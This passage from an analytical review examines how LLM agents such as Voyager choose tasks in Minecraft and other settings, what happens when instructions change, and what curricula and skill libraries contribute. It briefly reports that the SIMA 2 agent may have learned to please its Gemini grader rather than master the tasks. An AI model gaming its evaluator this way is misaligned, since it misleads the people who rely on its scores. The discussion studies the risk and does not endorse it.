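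Defenders can reply that a profile may include where the goal came from, as the table does, and that responsibility can be divided in the same way. Wang and colleagues would be responsible for an instruction to collect diverse things that didn't mention other people's property. Whoever connected Voyager to the shared world would be responsible for connecting it and for not stopping it. Both would remain responsible even though GPT-4 picked the house. Chan and colleagues similarly hold people responsible for systems whose behavior they did not foresee.

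This reply works for Voyager because its goal is written down and we know who wrote it. Nobody chose a goal in that sense for the agent that has no task. The person who ran that agent could still be responsible for the damage because they released it, but not because they gave it a goal.

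## What agents do when the instruction is changed or removed

Experiments can show whether an agent's choice of tasks depends on its instruction, though they cannot settle who is responsible for a goal. Researchers can remove the instruction, replace it with a narrower one, or keep it and remove the part of the agent that proposes tasks.

The three views of Voyager lead to different expectations. If agents set their own goals, they should keep finding things to do without an instruction. If they carry out their designers' instruction, their tasks should change when the instruction changes and stop when it is removed. If goal-setting comes in degrees, the instruction should limit the range of tasks, and the model and its circumstances should determine which tasks the agent picks within that range, so a vague instruction should produce more varied tasks than a narrow one.

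No result could refute any of the views outright. An agent with its own goals could still follow instructions, as a person with her own goals can do what her employer asks. An agent that keeps acting without an instruction may be following habits from its training, which are not instructions but may not be its own goals either.

### Agents told that they have no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents without assigning them a task. Each agent worked in cycles, and its closing note from one cycle became the input for the next. The agent's only tools let it save text in a memory and send messages to a human operator. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

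| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 read about ant colonies and then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a Python simulation but had no way to run it, so it worked through the code in text and found four bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

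Nobody suggested ants or ships to these agents, but they were instructed to explore. Szeider's prompt tells the agent that it has "no external task and can do what you want", but also describes it as "designed for continuous exploration" and says it "must proactively choose what to explore". This is close to Voyager's standing instruction with the references to Minecraft removed. An agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have been disobeying, so the runs show what models choose when told to explore, not whether they would explore without being told. The operator also had some influence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see what an agent does when free to investigate whatever interests it.

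The prompt was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why GPT-5 always built something and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. The low temperature settings, all 0.2 or below, would also have made repeated runs of one model more alike, although Grok 4 produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0. These results count against the view that the instruction determines the tasks. They also give little support to the opposing view, because a tendency that appears in every run of a model, whatever happens during the run, belongs to the model and not to a particular agent with its own history.

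The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* is more like Voyager, because it has a separate step in which the model names a task before starting work. The model was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and the agent could list, read and write files. When the user asked for nothing, it proposed a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, primes and palindromes, and several checkers for perfect or square numbers. These are common exercises for people learning to program, and the paper attributes them to the model's training data.

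The agent also sometimes finished a task without recording it in its long-term memory, or recorded the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. It produced the most varied tasks when the prompt encouraged it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. Voyager's program automatically keeps lists of completed and failed tasks, so some of the variety in Voyager's tasks probably comes from good record-keeping rather than from GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting.

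The agent looked through the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged it to explore, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same files. If GPT-4 behaved the same way in Minecraft, Voyager's exploration would depend on the sentence instructing it to explore, as the instruction view predicts. The agent also responded when a user asked for more novel tasks, but it did not save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

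These results fit the paper's view that every system prompt, even one as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment", constrains an agent's goals. However, the evidence comes from observations of one small model, with no counts of how often each behavior occurred.

More capable models find more to do. Cloos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left 13 of these agents there for 30 hours each. The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, bowled with the rock and arranged cubes into constellations. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 hourly sessions. At the start of a session, it reviewed the list of figures it had already made and chose a new one. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to choose tasks in roughly the same way.

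All 13 agents had the same model, starting files and island, but they spent their time differently. One tested how far it could throw things while jumping. The agent that drew the figures never climbed onto a platform and was one of several that spent some time doing nothing. Because the agents also shared a prompt and training data, these differences must come from chance and from what each agent had already done and written down. They are better evidence for self-set goals than Szeider's patterns, since they show choices that depend on an agent's own past.

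However, a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file, but they also shortened the system prompt, so either change could explain a difference between the groups. Training data also influenced what the agents did, since it covered basketball, bowling and Orion, even though the island was new to the model.

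Cloos and colleagues also had a language model rate how playful the first ten hours of each run were. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. Studies of small or older models may therefore underestimate how much a current model would do without a task.

### Changing only the prompt

These studies are hard to compare because they differ in models, tools and surroundings as well as in what the prompt asks for. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) kept the surroundings fixed and varied the prompt. Their agents worked in folders of made-up records from four public services: a city's budget round, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalog and a program for monitoring waterways. Each folder contained problems an agent could have dealt with, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. Only the agent could change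 its folder, so no new file or message from a colleague could prompt it to act.

Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." and "Explore the environment and decide what to do." A fourth assigned a specific task. Each of ten models ran 15 times with each prompt in each folder, for 2,400 runs in total. Kozachek and Srivastava later added 600 runs with a fifth prompt that pointed to the files without naming a task. They counted a run as productive if the agent created something, usually a file, or gave itself a task.

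| Prompt | Runs in which the agent read the records | Productive runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three open-ended prompts together | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The figures in the middle row cover nine of the models, because the tenth was no longer available.

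The jump from 18.7% to 86.0% is what one would expect of agents that carry out instructions. Without a task, most of them read the records, often several times, and did nothing further. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to contact anyone, so some of the runs that look idle might otherwise have become requests. The specific task also made agents less thorough, since half of them summarized the files without reading the records.

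Kozachek and Srivastava also found that differences between models were larger than differences between prompts. Under the open-ended prompts, Gemma-3-12B was never productive, Claude Sonnet 4 was productive in 32% of runs, and Apertus-8B in 90%. A high rate is not necessarily a sign of self-direction, though. In 64% of the runs in which Apertus-8B wrote a file, it wrote only boilerplate. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories, and in between it made four empty folders and wrote the same placeholder file three times.

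This study is the cleanest test of the instruction's effect, but its setting was very different from Minecraft. The agents had a folder of budget records and nothing like nightfall or hunger to react to. None had a skill library, and most of the models were small or already old when the study appeared. The finding that most agents do little without a task may therefore not hold for a stronger model in a world with more to react to.

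*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through a task. It left the action history, current observation, available actions and general operating instructions unchanged. The tests used text versions of household chores and science experiments, and a simulated online shop. The agents did not necessarily stop. In some responses, they pointed out that the task was missing and then took the next step anyway.

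An agent that keeps going after losing its instruction may be inferring the task from its own history. Voyager would be especially prone to this, because its task proposer, GPT-4, receives the list of completed tasks at every call. If someone deleted the standing instruction halfway through a run, GPT-4 would still have a good idea of what to suggest next from a list that included making a furnace and smelting iron. Continued exploration would then be weak evidence that the agent had adopted the goal.

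### The same instruction without Voyager's task proposer

Wang and colleagues told three agents to explore and collect as many items as possible, and two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, made little progress. ReAct collected four, four and two different items in its three trials, nearly all of them found on the surface, such as dirt, sand and bamboo. Reflexion collected five in each trial and once got as far as a crafting table. Both agents wrote code for the whole instruction, revised it three times and started again, and neither had a step for choosing a smaller task.

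The third agent, AutoGPT, did have such a step. GPT-4 broke the instruction into a list of subgoals, and wrote a new list whenever three subgoals in a row had failed to produce a new item. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25 different items, well short of Voyager, but the result suggests that an agent with a vague instruction needs some way of turning it into tasks.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to choosing tasks, because AutoGPT also lacked a skill library and a critic. It treated a subgoal as complete if the code ran without an error. ReAct lacked both as well, and it received no feedback on errors in its code.

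Voyager was prompted to seek better tools and equipment, and AutoGPT was not. Yet in two of its three trials, AutoGPT went from wooden to stone to iron tools, as Voyager did. Of the 36 different items AutoGPT collected across all its trials, 32 also appear in Voyager's lists. Both agents used GPT-4, which contains knowledge of how people usually play Minecraft, and both played a game in which an iron pickaxe requires a stone one. Much of Voyager's early curriculum probably comes from that knowledge and the game's requirements, and would have looked similar under a different prompt.

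### A single narrow goal

Faldor and colleagues describe four Gemini 4 Argon agents whose goal had a definite end, defeating the Ender Dragon. In the prompt, this was "the only criterion", and the agents could decide how to share the work. The game ran on Easy difficulty with cheats disabled. The agents won after just over 27 hours, 2,783 programs, and 229 chat messages.

Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labor. Another, auratian, replied within a minute with a different plan. The team soon settled into roles, with gyldenia gathering supplies, bulicame digging for diamonds, janesick smelting and making tools, and auratian working on the Nether portal. They lit the portal after an hour and 42 minutes.

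Most of what the agents did next makes sense only as preparation for the dragon. To find the portal to the End, players need Eyes of Ender, which they make from materials that two kinds of monster drop. One of these, the Enderman, drops pearls. It is nearly three blocks tall and teleports toward anyone who looks at it. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which Endermen could approach but not enter, and had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. A thrown Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest stronghold, so janesick threw two from different places and calculated that their paths would cross at a point that turned out to be 43 meters from the portal room.

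The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that crystals on top of ten stone pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It worked out that a player could stack dirt to climb beside a pillar and punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents deliberately jumped into the void and died because leaving the End empty would reset the dragon.

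Voyager's prompt forbids digging a shelter and discourages placing blocks, but these agents built bunkers, bridges and pillars of dirt because they needed them. The two sets of instructions led to very different tasks in games with nearly the same rules. Even behavior that looks like comradeship fits the objective. When auratian drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the time they would vanish, and bulicame recovered them two and a half minutes before then. Losing them would have set the team back hours.

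Although the goal was narrow, the agents' instructions didn't mention roles, chests or rescues, and the agents found their own ways past each obstacle. They told one another where to find chests and portals and which places to avoid, and they kept notes in a shared memory on how their tools malfunctioned. They wrote rules for fighting the dragon, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive and approaching the dragon only while it is perched.

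The agents also reused code heavily. They kept 146 pieces of code and data available between programs, including 42 helper functions for tasks such as counting items and keeping a player afloat. The most widely used piece that Faldor and colleagues mention, a counter that stopped leftover code from a program that had run out of time, appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. The agents had in effect started a skill library without being given one, although their general instructions did ask them to build reusable tools. The helpers that Faldor and colleagues describe are mostly small aids for writing programs, whereas each of Voyager's skills carries out a whole task.

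Before the dragon died, the agents wrote about 100 programs an hour. The session continued for about a day afterward, and they wrote only 56 more. Many human players keep building and exploring after the credits, but these agents nearly stopped once they had completed the objective they were given. This also favors the instruction view, though the count alone doesn't show why they nearly stopped, and their instructions were to pursue the objective, not to enjoy the game.

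Faldor and colleagues describe one run with one objective and no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same four agents would have done if told to explore or given no instruction. They also note that Gemini 4 Argon already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft. The deliberate jump into the void, for instance, is a shortcut that human players use. The instruction set the agents' goal, but much of how they pursued it probably came from the model's training.

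### A change of goal in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), which studied groups of language-model agents in Minecraft, comes closest to changing the standing instruction within the game. Its agents all had the same personality and the same community goal, to survive together and create an efficient village, but they took on different roles and largely kept to them over time. When further experiments changed the goal to creating a martial or an artistic society, the mix of roles changed to fit it.

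This is roughly what we would expect if goal-setting comes in degrees. The community goal influenced which roles appeared but did not assign them, and agents with identical instructions did different work. The agents also formed impressions of one another's goals, so an agent might have taken a role because its neighbors had left it vacant. Voyager has no neighbors, so its choices could not be explained this way.

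No published study appears to have changed only Voyager's standing instruction and left its task proposer, skill library and critic as they were. Researchers would have to change the request for new things in four places: the player's ultimate goal, the rule that tasks should be novel and interesting, the rule against shelters, and the prompt that GPT-3.5 uses to write questions about the game. They would also have to start each run with empty task lists, so that GPT-4 could not infer the old goal from earlier tasks. Judging by AutoGPT's results, the agent would probably still make a stone pickaxe early on, but it is much less certain that it would still pursue green dye or pufferfish.

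## How much the curriculum and the skill library improve play

In 2023 Wang and colleagues removed parts of Voyager one at a time to find out which matters most, since this can't be inferred from AutoGPT's poor results. Their experiments, and later ones with other agents, indicate that tasks need a workable order and that stored programs save effort. There is much less evidence that an agent plays better because it writes its own tasks.

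### Voyager and its rivals in 2023

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations per run. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. This is about 3.3 times AutoGPT's average of 19. Voyager also traveled 2.3 times as far.

Progress along the tech tree was measured by how many iterations an agent needed to make its first tool of each material. The fractions show how many runs succeeded.

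| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The best-known claim about Voyager, that it reaches milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents, comes from the first column:

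$$\frac{92}{6} \approx 15.3$$

The spread of 72 is almost as large as AutoGPT's average. If it is a standard deviation, the range within one deviation of the average is 20 to 164 iterations, which gives a ratio of about 3 to 27. The upper end exceeds the 160 iterations allowed. The three runs are good evidence that Voyager was faster, but they are too few and too varied to justify a figure as exact as 15.3. Voyager's lead also shrinks further up the tech tree, to 8.5 times for stone and 6.4 times for iron.

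According to the table, AutoGPT made iron tools in all three runs, but one of its three lists of collected items contains no tools. Wang and colleagues may have used separate runs for the two measures, or one of the records may be wrong.

Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three trials. It was probably a sword, since the item list for the third trial includes a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe.

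### Four tasks in a new world

Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, put the agent in a new world and gave it four new tasks, with up to 50 iterations per attempt. Voyager kept the skill library from its earlier exploration but did not use its task proposer. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT failed every attempt. The table gives the average number of iterations in successful attempts.

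| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | 0/3 | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library mainly made Voyager faster, cutting the average from about 30 iterations to 19. It helped AutoGPT more, raising its successes from none to four. AutoGPT had no part in writing the stored programs, so this is good evidence that they are useful in themselves.

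These results also affect how to read the diamond column in the first table. An agent with no library, told to make a diamond pickaxe, succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 iterations. The full Voyager agent, left to explore, made a diamond tool in one of three runs and needed 102. It was not told to look for diamonds and spent many iterations on other tasks, such as armor and fishing. Its slow progress therefore reflects its choice of tasks as well as its ability, so the tech tree is an imperfect measure of an agent meant to discover diverse things.

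### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Wang and colleagues counted the different items that each altered version of Voyager found. The last column shows approximate item counts, calculated from their percentages and ratios with Voyager's 63 items as the baseline.

| Change | Reported effect | Items found |
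|---|---|---|
| Random order of tasks | 93% fewer items | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | GPT-4 finds 5.7 times as many | 11 |
| No critic | 73% fewer items | 17 |
| No skill library | Discoveries level off late in the run | |
| Ten tasks written by a person | Fewer items than with the automatic curriculum | |

When Voyager was given tasks in a random order, it did about as badly as ReAct, so the choice of task matters a great deal, at least compared with a random order.

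Without the critic to check whether a task is complete, the agent writes four versions of every program, even if the first one worked. It can therefore attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations, while the complete Voyager can move on as soon as it succeeds. Part of the 73% loss comes from this wasted time, and another part presumably comes from leaving tasks unfinished.

The library matters less at the start of a run. Voyager reached wood and stone about as quickly without it, and the ranges for iron overlap (29 ± 11 without the library, 21 ± 7 with it). This makes sense because an agent that has completed five tasks has little to reuse. The benefit should grow as tasks require more steps, which fits the leveling off that Wang and colleagues observed without the library. The evidence from diamond tools is weak, since one success in three runs with the library is hard to distinguish from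 none without it.

The model that writes the code had a larger effect than the critic. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code, GPT-4 still proposed the tasks and judged the results, so the drop to about 11 items comes from weaker programs alone. A later release of GPT-4 performed about as well as the original.

### Whether it matters who writes the tasks

For the random order, Wang and colleagues repeatedly picked the next task from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained. Every task was therefore possible, but not necessarily at the agent's current location or with the items it had. It might have to make a diamond sword with an empty inventory, or look for cactus in a snowy area. Each failure could use up four iterations. The 93% drop is strong evidence that an agent needs tasks it can manage, but a person or a simple rule could also supply such tasks.

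The human-written list is no better a test of whether it helps for the agent to write its own curriculum. Its ten tasks led only to a diamond, but Wang and colleagues scored it on how many different items the agent found. A list that short was bound to lose to a curriculum that never runs out, however well a person had ordered it. Someone who knew Minecraft could have written a hundred tasks, with alternatives for deserts and snow. Wang and colleagues fairly object that this takes expertise and that a fixed list cannot respond to the agent's situation. Those are good practical reasons to automate the curriculum, but they don't show that the agent learns more by writing it. Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent learned far more when it practiced tasks in a good order, although people had written every task on its list.

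A more direct test would be to record the tasks from one Voyager run and give them, in the same order, to a second copy in the same world. If the second copy did equally well, writing its own tasks would have given the first copy no advantage. If the second copy did worse, this might only be because the tasks didn't suit its inventory. Researchers could check this with a program that picks tasks from a long prepared list according to what the agent is carrying.

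Later agents have also proposed their own practice tasks, but their results leave the same question open. *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays from images of the game and stores successful plans with the situations in which they worked. Several copies of the agent explore by proposing their own tasks and add to a shared memory. The main tests used more than 200 assigned tasks. JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 6% of attempts, and 12.5% at best, compared with 2.5% for VPT, an earlier model trained on videos. These rates are well below Voyager's three successes in three attempts, but JARVIS-1 used controls similar to a human player's and had no ready-made functions for mining or crafting. Its success rate also rose with game time, although a longer game gives any agent more chances.

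Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) went further in *SIMA 2* and trained an agent on tasks that a model had set. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a Gemini model further trained on recordings of people playing video games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. A second Gemini model sets tasks that look achievable from the agent's current situation, and a third watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The SIMA Team then trains the agent on its scored attempts. Unlike Voyager, SIMA 2 stores what it learns in its weights.

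The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent. They first used a fixed set of tasks written by people, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first, but after several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. However, the scores came from the same Gemini grader that had guided the training, so the agent may partly have learned what the grader rewards.

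In a second experiment, Gemini chose tasks that targeted the agent's weaker skills, such as using the crafting menu. When a person then directed the trained agent through ASKA's own tech tree, it got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than before. The two experiments used different measures, so they can't show whether the agent learned more from Gemini's tasks than from the list written by people.

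The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, a game it had not trained in, to see how it performed in an unfamiliar world. It succeeded at 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for its predecessor.

### Libraries written by people

If the benefit comes from stored programs, people could write them in advance. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent 40 basic functions and 183 ready-made skills built from them. Each skill checks whether the agent has what the skill needs and calls other skills to get anything missing, so the language model only has to pick the right skill. For example, the skill for mining a diamond first checks for an iron pickaxe. If the agent has none, it runs the skill for crafting one, which also obtains the materials.

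Liu and colleagues ran five basic tasks 120 times each. The agent took 6.5 minutes on average to obtain a diamond, and it did so within five minutes in 21.7% of runs, within ten in 92.5% and within 15 in all of them. The agent was far more reliable than Voyager, but this result mostly measures how good the programs are, because people had already worked out the sequence that Voyager had to discover.

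In fights, where the agent has to decide which weapons and armor to make, the model mattered more. Liu and colleagues used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model. With the ready-made library, it killed a zombie in four of eight attempts. After training on questions and answers from the Minecraft Wiki, it succeeded in all eight attempts with the same library.

In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) gave an agent the 183 skills and ran it on their own test, which covers six steps of the tech tree. With an open model as its planner, the agent completed every step at the first attempt in all three trials. The researchers' own agent, which had to write its skills, completed 67% of the steps at the first attempt and all of them by the third, and ended up with only 30 skills. A tested library can replace learning for tasks that its authors foresaw,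 but it gives the agent no way to handle other tasks.

Ready-made skills are not always enough, even for familiar tasks. ADAM, another agent that Shi and colleagues tested, has 47 hand-written skills but must work out by experiment what each one requires and produces. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it made a diamond tool in all three runs. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker open model, it made a stone tool in one of three runs and got no further.

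### Newer models in Voyager's design

Two groups have run Voyager with newer models. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and changed the prompts only as much as they had to. Shi and colleagues ran Voyager's published code with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table gives the average number of iterations in successful runs.

| Model | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
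|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (3/3) | 19 (3/3) | 25 (2/3) | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (6/6) | 13 (6/6) | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6/6) | 24 (6/6) | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |

None of the newer models beat the original, so a later release date alone does not ensure better results. Smyth and Suglia stopped their runs at 30 iterations and counted only pickaxes, so their row is not exactly comparable with the others. They also warn that Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts for GPT-4, and that prompts written for GPT-4o might close the gap. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next are small models, so the table does not show how the strongest current models would do.

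Smyth and Suglia also gave GPT-4o screenshots. This made almost no difference to gathering and crafting, but it let the critic check buildings. They then rewrote the task proposer's prompt so that the player's ultimate goal was to "build as many diverse things as possible". In 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures, mostly simple ones like poles and walls, and succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted.

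The original Voyager avoided building and VoyagerVision built because their designers told them to. This fits the view that such agents carry out instructions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because Smyth and Suglia also changed the model, the critic's prompt and the agent's access to images.

### Repairing skills after they fail

Voyager adds a program to its library after one success and normally doesn't revise it afterward, while Shi and colleagues' agent keeps revising its skills. Each skill has a record of what it requires and what it should achieve, and the agent plans backward from the goal, choosing skills that meet the remaining requirements. It queries the language model for a new plan only when no stored skill fits.

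When a program fails, the language model checks the skills that ran, from the top down, to identify which were at fault. It then repairs those skills from the bottom up. One early program for crafting a wooden pickaxe failed because it did not count the planks needed to make the sticks, and the repair corrected the count. About half of all faults were miscalculations of this kind.

Constant revision could also damage programs that work. The agent therefore revises a skill less often as it becomes more reliable:

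$$P(\text{revise}) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(5(0.6 - V)\big) + 0.1$$

$V$ is the skill's success rate minus a penalty for having few trials, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A new skill has $V = 0$, so it has a 96% chance of being revised when the model finds it at fault. For a skill with $V$ close to 1, the chance is about 21%.

The next table shows how many runs produced a diamond tool under each combination of design and model.

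| Design | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| ADAM | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Shi and colleagues' agent | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| The same agent without repairs | 0/3 | Not tested |

These comparisons are the best available evidence on whether the model or the design matters more. Changing Voyager's model made a difference of one successful run in six, while changing the design raised the number of successful runs from three in 12 to all 12. Without repairs, Shi and colleagues' agent made iron tools about as quickly as Voyager but never made a diamond one. For ADAM, however, the outcome depended entirely on the model. A stronger model seems to help more when the design leaves more for it to get right.

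The advantage in speed is less clear than the advantage in reliability. With GPT-5-mini, Shi and colleagues' agent needed 35 iterations to make a diamond tool, and Voyager needed 99 in the runs where it succeeded. But the new agent also processed about 3.5 times as much text per task. If tasks take a similar number of iterations in both systems, the extra text cancels out the saving in iterations.

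Shi and colleagues also tested whether agents keep the abilities they gain. They gave each agent a fixed sequence of seven tasks, from mining wood to crafting an iron pickaxe, and retested it on earlier tasks as it mastered later ones. Their agent continued to succeed, while Voyager's success rate fell quickly. This is surprising, because a stored program does not change. The failures probably come from how Voyager finds and uses its programs, or from programs that worked only in the situation where the critic approved them.

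Tidying the library afterward did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, reorganized 58 of Voyager's skills to remove repeated code. On a sequence of nine crafting and mining tasks, the agent with the tidied library succeeded 68.75% of the time, and Shi and colleagues' agent 84.62%. These rates are consistent with 11 successes in 16 attempts and 11 in 13, so the difference may depend on very few attempts.

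### Whether stronger models still need these parts

Some of what designers supply becomes unnecessary as models improve. Shi and colleagues' prompts include a reminder of which tools can mine which materials. Without it, Qwen3-Coder-Next correctly diagnosed 67% of the failures caused by too weak a tool, down from 100%, and claimed, for example, that raw iron does not exist in Minecraft. GPT-5-mini still diagnosed 98% correctly. Li likewise lists gains for weaker models as a recurring pattern in research on skill libraries.

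The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon had no curriculum or skill library from their designers, so a strong enough model evidently doesn't need to be given either. Those agents did write and share their own helper functions, though, and GPT-6 Astra got much further in Su and colleagues' tests when it could keep files. Strong models still seem to benefit from a place to store what they learn, but they may no longer need people to fill it or to build a separate component that chooses their tasks.

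Strong models also depend on the interface people give them. The SIMA Team tested two Gemini models without gameplay training, using a keyboard and mouse in the games on which SIMA 2 had trained. The models succeeded at only 3.2% and 7% of the tasks. Voyager's model avoids that difficulty because it has functions for walking, mining and crafting, which were available to every version of Voyager in these comparisons.

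Comparing published scores cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the design. Li avoids ranking systems across papers unless they share a test setup, because the model, tools and method of judging often change together. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run several models, including the strongest, in four versions of the same agent: with both a curriculum and a library, with only the curriculum, with only the library, and with neither. All versions would need the same worlds and token budget, with prompts adapted to each model. If only weak models did much worse without the two parts, the parts would be making up for the models' weakness. If strong models did much worse too, the design would be adding something that better models do not supply.

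Such an experiment would need many more runs than anyone has published for Voyager. Researchers need a little over 30 runs of each version to distinguish a true success rate of one in three from one of two in three, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. Shi and colleagues' agent reached a diamond tool for about $1.76 a run, so 32 runs would cost about $56 with a small model. But their agent already makes a diamond tool every time, so a comparison of stronger models would need a harder target. Obsidian might be a suitable target for small models, since the agent obtained it in only one of its six runs with GPT-5-mini and in none with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

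## Whether stored skills change what the agent goes on to do

The stored programs that make Voyager faster could also affect what it does next. If so, the agent's direction would depend partly on which skills it has stored, as well as on its instruction, its model and its surroundings.

According to Li, changes to the skill library alter an agent's later actions by affecting which skills it retrieves, how it combines them and what happens when it runs them. In Voyager, these steps come after GPT-4 has chosen the task, so the library can affect the choice of task only indirectly.

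### The route to Voyager's task proposer

The task proposer's prompt doesn't include the skill library, so a skill can influence the next task only through its results, such as a new item in the inventory or a task listed as completed instead of failed.

Suppose researchers copy a Voyager run while the agent is beside a river, and delete the program craftFishingRod from one copy's library. Everything else stays the same, including the lists of past tasks. Both copies are carrying sticks and string, but they left their fishing rod in a chest during an inventory clean-up.

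| | Copy with craftFishingRod | Copy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Next task | Catch 1 fish | Catch 1 fish |
| Code for the rod | One line that calls the stored program | GPT-4 has to write it again |
| Result | Success on the first attempt | Four failures |
| What the task proposer receives | A raw cod, and the task on the completed list | No fish, and the task on the list of tasks that are too hard |
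| Plausible task after that | Cook 1 cod | Mine 3 copper ore |

The first task is probably the same for both copies, because the task proposer receives identical prompts and runs at a low temperature. The copies diverge only because one of them fails. If the second copy had caught a fish on its third attempt, it would have been two prompting iterations behind but otherwise in much the same position.

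Some invented figures show how often this might happen. Say each attempt succeeds 80% of the time with the stored program and 40% of the time without it, and ignore what GPT-4 learns from its errors. The chance of failing all four attempts is then

$$0.2^4 \approx 0.002 \quad \text{with the program, and} \quad 0.6^4 \approx 0.13 \quad \text{without it.}$$

On any one task, a missing program usually only slows the agent down. But over 20 tasks of this kind, a copy without the relevant programs has a 94% chance of failing at least one that could have sent it in a different direction, compared with 3% for a copy that has them. It would also attempt only about 74 tasks in 160 iterations, compared with 128 for the other copy, so a library that only added speed would still change how far the agent got.

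How a program carries out its task can also affect what the agent does next. One program for mining iron might dig a shaft, while another walks to ore in the side of a cliff. The critic would approve both, since it checks the iron in the inventory. But the task proposer's prompt lists the blocks and creatures around the agent, so it might include redstone after the first program and sheep after the second. An agent that kept reusing the shaft program would keep receiving suggestions suited to a mine, even without any instruction to favor mining.

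Voyager is prompted to do new things, so having a skill makes the task it was learned for less likely to come up again and makes tasks that build on it more likely. The list of completed tasks therefore does not encourage the agent to specialize. A person who becomes good at fishing often fishes more, whereas Voyager would have a reason to move on to cooking the fish.

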